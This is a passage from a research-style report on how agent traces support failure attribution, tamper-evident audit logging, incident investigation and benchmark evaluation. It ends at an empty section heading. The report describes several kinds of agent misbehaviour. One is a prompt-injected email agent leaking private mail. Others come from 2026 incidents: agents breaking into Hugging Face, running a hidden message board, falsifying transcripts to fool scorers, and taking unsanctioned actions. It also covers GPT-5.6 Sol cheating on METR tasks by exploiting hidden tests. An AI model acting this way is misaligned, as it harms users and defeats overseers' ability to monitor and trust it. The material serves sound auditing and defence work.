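*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this kind of control to test diagnoses of failed runs, comparing reruns that contain a changed action with paired reruns that keep the original. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) regenerates one step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests used synthetic cases with known correct answers. The need to carry out the altered run is explicit in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). NeuroTaint's judge only predicts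 what would happen in that run.

A change that prevents the harm does not necessarily identify its cause. Replacing the outsider's address just before the send call would protect the private email, but the agent would already have followed the planted instruction. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges this distinction and credits any diagnosis that leads to an effective intervention, whether or not it finds the earliest cause.

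### What the records would show about the hijacked email

The table applies these methods to the Project X run in which the private email reached the outsider.

| Record | What it would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls without results | The agent read the mailbox and then sent a private email to an outside address | Where the agent got the address |
| Log with full results | An outsider's email contained the address and an instruction to send the top email | Whether the agent followed the instruction |
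| Dependency graph | The recipient matches an address in the outsider's email, and the body matches another email | Why the agent chose that body, since it contains none of the instruction's wording |
| Agent's stated reasons | The explanation that the agent gave for sending the email | Whether the explanation is true |
| Independently intercepted calls | The recipient and body that the mail tool actually received | Why the agent chose them |
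| Labels from the run | Untrusted text was in the context when the agent proposed the email | Which untrusted text mattered |
| Repeated reruns with and without the outsider's email | How much that email changed the chance of the private email being sent | Whether the restored context matches the original |

The full results would probably convince most investigators in this case, because the planted instruction describes exactly what the agent did and the address appears nowhere else. Reruns would add certainty but might not be worth the effort. Reruns matter much more in cases like the refund, where the customer's false claim changed which tool the agent chose but left no text in the call.

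### How accurately people and models locate failures

The Project X run is short, but some agents work for hours. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for periods from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 found it difficult to recover what an agent had decided and why. In a separate study with 14 participants, Suh and colleagues tested Atlas, which displays a run as a branching tree of decisions. Participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, than with an ordinary chat workspace. These self-ratings are weak evidence of how often people identify the right decision.

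Researchers have also tested whether language models can find the mistakes. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 traces from agents that searched the web or fixed software bugs. Experts marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the following scores.

| Traces | Correct location | Correct location and type of error |
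|---|---|---|
| Web search (GAIA) | 54.6% | 18.3% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 23.8% | 5.0% |

Part of the difficulty was the length of the software traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Three of the eight models could not accept them as input. The models were particularly poor at recognising when an agent had lost track of earlier context, and nearly all scored zero on such errors.

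Many errors in a trace are harmless, so an investigator may want to find only the one that caused the failure. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. In one example, a team of agents named the wrong region for infant formula sales. A small model attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6, but the decisive error was at step 2, where an agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date.

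Zhang and colleagues produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems, using two methods:

- **Replay of failed runs.** A model that knew the correct answer proposed a correction for each step in turn, and the agents continued from there. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error.
- **Fault injection.** The researchers took a successful run, corrupted one step, and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was the decisive error.

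Fault injection gives more reliable labels because the researchers know where they put the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also uses it, with software that introduces faults between an agent and its tools and logs each one in a separate record. However, artificial faults may be easier to find than natural mistakes.

The replay method can label too early a step as the decisive error because, as published, it reruns each step only once. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in 30% of attempts, and in one failed run the real mistake came at step 6. Each rerun from one of the five earlier steps has a 30% chance of success, even if the correction was useless. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and the method would label a harmless step as the decisive error. Repeated reruns with the original action would expose this problem.

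Zhang and colleagues used their labelled runs to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that locates decisive errors. They tested it on Who&When, a separate benchmark of failed runs with human labels. The table shows the models' results without access to the correct answer.

| Model | Hand-crafted set: right agent | Hand-crafted set: right step | Automated set: right agent | Automated set: right step |
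|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4% | 6.9% | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |

AgenTracer-8B was better than the larger models at naming the responsible agent in the hand-crafted set, but it had no clear advantage in finding the responsible step. Based on the scores, the hand-crafted set appears to contain 58 runs. If so, AgenTracer-8B found the step in only one more run than Claude Sonnet 4. On the automated set, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better at finding the step.

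All these scores come from models current in 2025, so they don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. *ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, still describes the reported step accuracies on Who&When as low. It also cites TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark on which models located failures more accurately when they had the full execution trace and an environment for reproducing the run.

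## Is the record complete, unaltered and available in time?

An investigator who reconstructs the hijacked Project X run has to rely on its log. If somebody has changed an entry since the run, the reconstruction will be based on false information. If the harness never recorded a call, the investigator may not know that it happened. Even an accurate, complete log does little to help the victim if nobody reads it for three months.

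Incomplete, altered and late records need different remedies. Cryptography can reveal later changes to a log, but it cannot supply entries the harness never wrote or make anyone read the log.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

With a good hash function, any change to a text changes its hash, or fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

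A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the log of the hijacked run has three entries, and the software represents their contents as numbers: 14 for reading the mailbox, 27 for sending the private email to the outsider, and 35 for telling the user that the summary has gone out. The rule is

hᵢ = (3 × hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 100

where xᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint (0 at the start), and "mod 100" keeps only the last two digits. The first fingerprint is 14. The second is 3 × 14 + 27 = 69. The third is 3 × 69 + 35 = 242, which becomes 42.

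Now somebody replaces the outsider's address in entry 2 with the manager's, which changes the content from 27 to 31. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 73 for that entry, but the log contains 69. Changing the 69 to 73 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 54 instead of the recorded 42.

| Version of the log | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Result of the check |
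|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 69 | 42 | Consistent |
| Entry 2 altered | 14 | 69 in the log, 73 by calculation | 42 | Broken at entry 2 |
| Entry 2 deleted | 14 | – | 42 in the log, 77 by calculation | Broken at entry 3 |
| Entry 2 deleted and the rest recomputed | 14 | – | 77 | Consistent |

The last row shows the method's weakness. The rule is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can remove the private email, recompute the later fingerprints, and leave a chain that passes every check. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, makes the fingerprints much longer but doesn't prevent this.

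Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source Python package that keeps such a chain for agents. Brian Kuan designed the package to run inside the agent and write one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. A customer can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. The article points out that an operator can delete an embarrassing day's records and reseal the chain. The same operator could also alter a record and reseal the chain, so the article goes too far when it says that a chain the operator holds proves that nobody altered a record.

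### Witnesses, signatures and hardware attestation

An outside witness makes resealing detectable. At regular intervals, the recorder sends the witness the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The witness doesn't need to see the content. In the toy example, the witness would hold a count of 3 and a fingerprint of 42. The resealed log, with two entries and a final fingerprint of 77, would match neither.

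This protects only the entries up to the latest deposit. If the recorder contacts the witness once an hour, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. The witness must also be independent, since a vendor that acts as its own witness gives its customers no extra assurance. Kuan therefore hopes to fund his work by running a witness service for vendors.

A digital signature shows who sealed the log. The recorder signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. An intruder who reaches the log but not the key can no longer reseal it unnoticed, but the operator who holds the key still can. The key therefore has to be kept where the agent's tools can't reach it.

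Hardware attestation lets an auditor check whether the recorder has been modified. A protected component in the computer hashes the recorder's software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator can't extract. The auditor can then compare the hash with that of the published version. If the hardware releases the log's signing key only to that version, a modified recorder can't produce valid signatures. Attestation doesn't show that the recorder received every event, and an operator might feed a shortened history through the genuine program, so a witness remains useful.

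*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log protection at four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. At the top level, a third party can verify the log without relying on the original system. But the scale has no separate level for an outside witness, so an owner could rewrite a log, sign it again and still get the highest rating. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed offer tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and Wang and colleagues likewise found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces.

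### What an audit record has to contain

Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and emails someone on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. They set five requirements, applied here to that email.

| Requirement | The auditor's question | What a weak log might lack |
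|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recipient and text of the email |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | An earlier version that a policy check blocked, and a person's approval of the second |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | A field that shows whether approval came before sending |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent that delegated the task, or the add-on that made the call |
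| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

The second row shows why a list of successful calls is not enough. Without the blocked attempt, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent a normal email or reworded one until it passed the check. Gaps in the log are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean nobody approved the email or the harness didn't record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

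A check of a rule against a log can therefore have three results: the run complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. The paper proves that the result is always the third when the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, even if more events of the same kind are logged. For example, the plain log of the Project X run can't show whether the agent broke a rule against using addresses from outsiders' messages.

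The paper uses the AEGIS firewall to show that better logs are feasible. AEGIS records the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call, then chains and signs the entries. Nian and colleagues attribute the firewall's short delay to both checking calls and keeping tamper-evident records, but the components they list for that measurement don't include signing, so it's unclear how much delay signing adds. AEGIS records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of delegation behind the call.

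If the logs are missing, the agents' text may still contain evidence of which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues slightly shift each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only the holder of a key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor could attribute 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, that fell to 21% to 24%, while a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Rival methods scored no more than 4%, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple choice among the agents, but 21% to 24% is still a poor basis for assigning blame. The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it can't show whether they complied with a policy.

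### Three incidents from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In late July, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The table shows when each incident happened and when others learned of it.

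| Incident | Activity | Noticed | Reported | Records used for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with preparation elsewhere from at least 9 July | By Hugging Face in the week of its 16 July disclosure; by OpenAI on 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | Some of the agents' logs, Hugging Face's platform logs, and OpenAI's transcripts and system records |
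| Australian portal | 18 June | No date given | To the responsible agency on 10 September | None named |
| AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Publicly on 4 August | Unusual outgoing data transfers led to an investigation of 122 test runs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of the "full" log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 events. The company was more cautious in a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which counts about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover" over four and a half days. Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside machine that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform logs. It could decipher most of the encrypted content, but not all.

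The figure of 17,600 is therefore a minimum. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the entries is missing, because the total is unknown. If the system that wrote the agents' logs had regularly sent an entry count to a witness, investigators could have subtracted the number of recovered entries from that count to find how many were missing.

The volume of the log was itself a problem. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without a break. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. An organisation that plans to analyse logs this way should test its model in advance, because a refusal during an incident delays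 the analysis.

OpenAI had records of the activity well before it understood them. Its technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let supposedly isolated agents communicate.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
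- **5 July:** After an outage, another alert led staff to evidence that agents had compromised an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **19 July:** A third alert started the investigation that uncovered the link to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the rebuild cleared the live message board. It also says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or its significance, although another team had seen it more than a month earlier. The evidence was available in time to prevent the intrusion of 11 July, but it didn't reach people who recognised what it meant.

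OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which also examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate doesn't show how soon the system would detect an unfamiliar kind.

Some of the agents' transcripts were inaccurate from the start. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the falsifications were meant to deceive the software that scored the test, not human investigators.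 A hash chain would have preserved these false entries unchanged, but an independent record, such as Hugging Face's platform logs, could help to expose them.

In the UK test, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but up to three days passed before anyone noticed the activity, which AISI's technical paper dates to 25–28 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

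The Australian case had the longest delay. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, the access took place on 18 June, and Services Australia, the government agency concerned, was notified 84 days later, on 10 September. The article doesn't break down this period. OpenAI may have spent most of it unaware of the access, which would call for better monitoring, or it may have discovered the access early and been slow to report it, which would call for a faster decision to notify. The dates come from a secondary account, so they are less certain than those in the other two cases.

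In the July cases at Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI, the first signal came from ordinary security monitoring of networks, accounts or servers. The agents' transcripts became important later, when investigators wanted to know what the agents had been trying to do. An operator who records only prompts and tool calls may therefore miss the first signs of an incident, even though those records would be useful for investigating it.

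### Who holds the logs, and for how long

The records of a single incident often belong to several organisations. On 16 July, Hugging Face had records of thousands of attacker actions but did not know which model had produced them. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, had not connected them with the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

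Shared identifiers finally linked the two investigations. OpenAI reports that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Without these matches, the companies would have had to compare times and actions, which is slower and less certain.

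An outside investigator depends on whoever holds the logs. Wijk and his two co-investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without payment from the company. Under their agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had to reconstruct message times, and warn of small errors. Their access was unusually good, but it came from a voluntary arrangement. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that model providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outsiders.

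Some evidence, such as the assembled context, the model's internal activations and data in transit, may exist only while the model is running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start by collecting the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. An operator has to set up this collection before an incident, because nobody can recover a context that the harness has discarded.

Stored logs also expire. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, so in a three-day incident like AISI's, the logs from the first two days would be gone before anyone noticed. A 30-day limit would be long enough for that incident, but the logs would have been deleted well before Services Australia was notified of its own. An operator can set a more sensible limit based on how long its incidents usually go undiscovered. It should also be able to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, as OpenAI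 did in effect when it preserved the compromised service's storage.

### The privacy cost of full traces

A full trace of the Project X run contains every email the agent read, including those irrelevant to the summary. An operator that keeps traces for a year also keeps a second copy of part of the mailbox, which an intruder can steal or an employee can misuse. Traces can also contain passwords and access tokens. Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own computers, and one advantage it saw was that the credentials in the log never left its environment.

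Halo-record keeps raw arguments out of the log by storing a hash of each value and a summary. It removes secrets and personal data from the summary by matching common formats. Pattern matching will catch a credit card number more reliably than a sentence about somebody's illness.

Hashing a value in the log does not hide it if there are few possible values. For example, anyone with access to the log can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates of birth from the past century and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this kind of guessing as long as the key stays secret.

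Removing content from the log also removes evidence. If the log contains separate hashes for the address in the outsider's email and for the recipient of the agent's message, an auditor can see that the two match, but cannot read the planted instruction or recognise an address that the agent reformatted. One compromise is to keep the chain of hashes for a long time and to keep the full text for a shorter period in a separate encrypted store with few authorised readers. The chain still passes its check after the operator deletes the text. If the chain included the text, deleting one person's data would break it.

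Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how operators collect and keep evidence, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem. The level of detail recorded can depend on the risk. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that an agent summarising public documents needs less recording than one that moves money or sends messages to outsiders.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

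The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that summarises project emails would normally not be. As adopted in 2024, the Act divides the duties as follows:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
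|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months as well |

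Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum, and both retention articles mention data protection law in particular. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or a witness, nor a record of which data shaped each argument of a tool call. A system could therefore comply with the logging articles even if an auditor couldn't tell where a recipient's address came from.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

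Article 73 of the Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. The period begins only then, so the rule does not limit how long an incident can remain undiscovered in the logs.

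## How do traces change the results of evaluations?

Researchers also use traces to check whether an agent's test score is right. End-state scoring measures only the result of a run, such as whether the final database contains the correct booking. Path scoring uses the trace to assess how the agent reached that result.

### The end state and the path

Suppose a company requires its agent to ask the user before placing an order, and the agent orders the right item without asking. The shop's database looks the same as after a compliant run, so end-state scoring gives full marks. Only the trace shows that the agent skipped the question. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy violation.

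End-state scoring can also miss a harmful attempt that failed by luck. Suppose the hijacked Project X agent tries to send the private email, but the call fails because the mail server is down. The end state is the same as if the agent had ignored the attacker or a check had refused the call.

| Why the outsider received nothing | Attack successful? | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored the planted instruction | No | No call to the outsider's address |
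| A check refused the call | No | The call and the refusal |
| The mail server was down | No | The call and the error |

In the third case, the same attack would probably succeed once the server worked again. Kirgis and colleagues describe a real attempt that failed in a similar way, when OpenAI's o3 searched a coding task's metadata for a leaked solution and didn't find one.

Path scoring can mislead too, because an agent may take a wrong step and then correct it. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, experts reviewed 40 decisions where the agent should not have run a particular analysis. Under path scoring, 17% of these were correct, while experts who read the final reports accepted 50%. In 15 of 32 path failures, the agent had left the invalid result out of its report or used an acceptable alternative. An unnecessary calculation does little harm if nobody relies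 on it, but an email sent by mistake can do harm even if the agent leaves it out of its final answer.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated it at about 110 minutes for leading models of early 2025, such as o3.

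The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

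Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take an expert 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The table shows how much its success rate depends on the way the cheating is counted, with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
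| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the invented example, the horizon would be below, about or above 20 hours, although the agent did exactly the same things each time.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't describe how METR found the cheating, but the earlier *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two filters METR has used. One picks out runs with unusually high scores, and the other uses a second model to look for suspicious behaviour. Both raise many false alarms, so people then read the selected runs.

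In a comparison on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both filters found the same two cases of cheating. The model alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one more. Nobody knows how many cases both missed. The score filter also doesn't work on tasks graded only as pass or fail. For a later collection of 10,919 transcripts, METR (2025) also used keyword searches, and people reviewed 2,690 of the runs. METR has since improved its automated monitors, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

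METR considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. All of them depend on which runs METR identified as cheating, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

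Each treatment also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for exploits that may work only in the test. Discarding the runs avoids both problems only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly, and it may well cheat more on the hard ones. An evaluator would have to close the loophole and rerun the task to find out what the model would have done without the exploit.

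METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also warns that if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have learned to evade detection.

### What large reviews of benchmark logs found

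In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 examine 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks and answer specific questions, such as whether the agent had violated an instruction or taken a shortcut.

The transcripts revealed problems that the scores did not:

- **Shortcuts:** In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online, although some didn't use them. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, one agent inserted made-up values into the code after it failed to run.
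- **A broken test:** A ready-made agent supplied with τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, had examples from the test itself in its prompt. The researchers discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and excluded the results.
- **Unsafe actions:** An agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would give this run the same zero as one where the agent declined to book.

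On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged 45% of successful runs for violating an instruction. The researchers give the example of an agent that says a bar has wheelchair access without checking any source. A correct answer was therefore not reliable evidence that the agent had done the research.

People checked samples of the flagged runs for three of the questions.

| Benchmark | What GPT-5 looked for | Flagged runs checked | Flags that people confirmed |
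|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Violated instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Agents verifying their own results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-Bench Airline | Violated instructions | 36 | 94% |

These figures show that most flags were right, but not how many cases GPT-5 missed. Kapoor and colleagues didn't check the unflagged runs because looking for missed cases in long transcripts takes much more work.

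Kirgis and colleagues, a team that included some of the same members, later found that scores can also be too low. They examined runs from 13 models on the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline and judged 25 of the tasks faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

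Part of this increase comes from the method. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and their instructions to the model judges covered only failed runs. They would therefore have been less likely to find faults that made a task too easy.

GPT-5's verdicts matched the researchers' on 72% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched on 80%. Both models flagged nearly all the faulty tasks but also some sound ones. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would have discarded 12 sound tasks along with 23 faulty ones. However, the verdicts from an earlier manual review by a team at Amazon matched the researchers' on only 82% of tasks, so some of the disagreement probably comes from tasks that are hard to judge.

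The logs also showed that agents with similar scores differed in safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

Evaluators can find some of a benchmark's faults before running any agent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit the task definitions and scoring code of ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects across its 102 tasks, including tasks that nobody could solve and scoring code that rejected correct solutions. Such an audit can't reveal every shortcut an agent might find, so evaluators still need traces.

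### What existing benchmarks measure about provenance

A benchmark can publish full traces without testing whether anyone can work out what caused what. Wang and colleagues surveyed 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole provenance chain, which runs from evidence and tool results, through memory updates and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its external effects and any later repair.

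The survey rates each benchmark by what it has released. A benchmark gets the top rating for a capability only if it provides correct labels for individual cases and a score calculated from them. It gets a middle rating if the capability appears in the released data without full labels or without a score. Wang and colleagues then gave each of six benchmark families the rating of its best member.

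Two capabilities have separate rating rules. The top rating for provenance relations requires labels for at least three of the survey's nine types of relation, such as "derive" and "depend-on". The top rating for recovery requires a benchmark to score whether the agent repaired the damage. No benchmark family reached the top rating for either capability. TaintBench, for example, labels only one type of relation, whether an untrusted source influenced a sensitive call.

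Rating each family by its best member favors higher ratings, so that rule did not create these gaps. But the catalogue comes from the survey's curated collection, and a suitable benchmark may exist outside it. The survey team also coded the entries jointly, without an independent second coder, so there is no measure of how often another team would agree. The ratings record whether a feature is present, not how good it is.

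Adding more tasks would not fill the gaps, because somebody first has to decide which relations are correct. Two careful annotators may disagree about whether an agent depended on a passage that it read but didn't need. Wang and colleagues suggest three solutions:

- accept any graph from a set of defensible ones
- score each link separately, and give more weight to links that more annotators marked
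- keep only the links that replay shows to be necessary

The third option relies least on opinion, but it misses sources that duplicate each other and needs at least one rerun for every possible link.

### Why a defence can perform differently on a live agent

An evaluator can test a defence on stored traces by checking whether it allows each recorded call. A live agent may change its plan after a refusal, which a fixed recording can't show. In Zhang and colleagues' scheduling example, the user only wants to know which calendar slots are free, and RAC refuses the assistant's attempt to search the user's emails. The table compares a replay of this run with what might happen live.

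| Step | Recorded run without RAC | Replay with RAC | Possible live run with RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Search the user's emails | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | Message a colleague to reschedule | Not reached | The agent lists the free slots, or looks for background in shared files |

The replay shows that RAC stops the recorded sequence, but not whether the assistant then answers the user's question or tries another unauthorised source.

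Stored traces can therefore make a defence look too strong. Suppose a check blocks 95 of 100 recorded attacks, which suggests an attack success rate of 5%. In a live test, 40 of the 95 blocked agents try another route, and the check misses 10 of these new attempts, so the true rate is 15%.

Traces can also make a defence look more disruptive than it is. The tests of Agent-Sentry counted a legitimate run as lost if the system blocked any of its calls, but a live agent might have recovered and finished the task. Kapoor and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary errors. Their logs showed where an agent had failed, but not whether it would have succeeded without that error or made another one later, and they could not afford the replays needed to find out.

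Stored traces are still useful for a first comparison because every defence receives the same calls. They work well for measuring delay and how often a defence wrongly refuses a call. Measuring the attack success rate or utility in use requires repeated live runs with and without the defence, which can be prohibitively expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to rely on single runs for most of their evaluations, even though they were not testing a defence.

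## How can one agent combine all three checks?

The three kinds of check need many of the same facts. When the hijacked Project X agent proposes to email an outsider, the harness needs the source of the address to refuse the call. Label tracking needs the same source if the agent saves the address to memory, and an investigator needs it later to explain the attempt. A combined design records the source once, when the address enters the run, for all three purposes.

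### How AGATE shares its records

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, describe a gate with adapters for three agent harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. AGATE applies fixed rules, without a language model, to three kinds of stored information:

- Operator declarations name the permitted tools, protected files and trusted destinations. The operator writes them outside the conversation, so nothing the agent reads can change them.
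- A ledger holds grants that the agent uses up. A grant from a user's approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Operators can also issue broader grants in advance, with limits on amounts.
- Source records contain the paths of files the agent has read and fingerprints of 12-character passages from files, web pages and tool results.

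For a call that crosses a boundary set by the operator, such as an email to another company, the gate works as follows:

1. It looks for a declaration or grant that covers the call. A document's claim that the user has approved something does not count.
2. Even if a grant covers the tool, it compares the parts of the call that carry data with the source records, and refuses the call if the policy forbids that data from going to that destination.
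3. It refuses a few known dangerous forms of command.
4. If the call repeats an earlier effect, such as a write to the same file, it requires a new approval.
5. If the call passes, the gate deducts one use from the grant and lets the tool run.

The adapters also write each event, and each decision with its reasons, to an append-only log. Software builds a graph of sessions, actions and data from the log, and can rebuild the graph by replaying the log. An investigator can then see which rule the gate applied and which source match it used, instead of inferring them. The gate keeps its working state separately from the log, so a slow log doesn't delay a call.

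### What the tests of AGATE found

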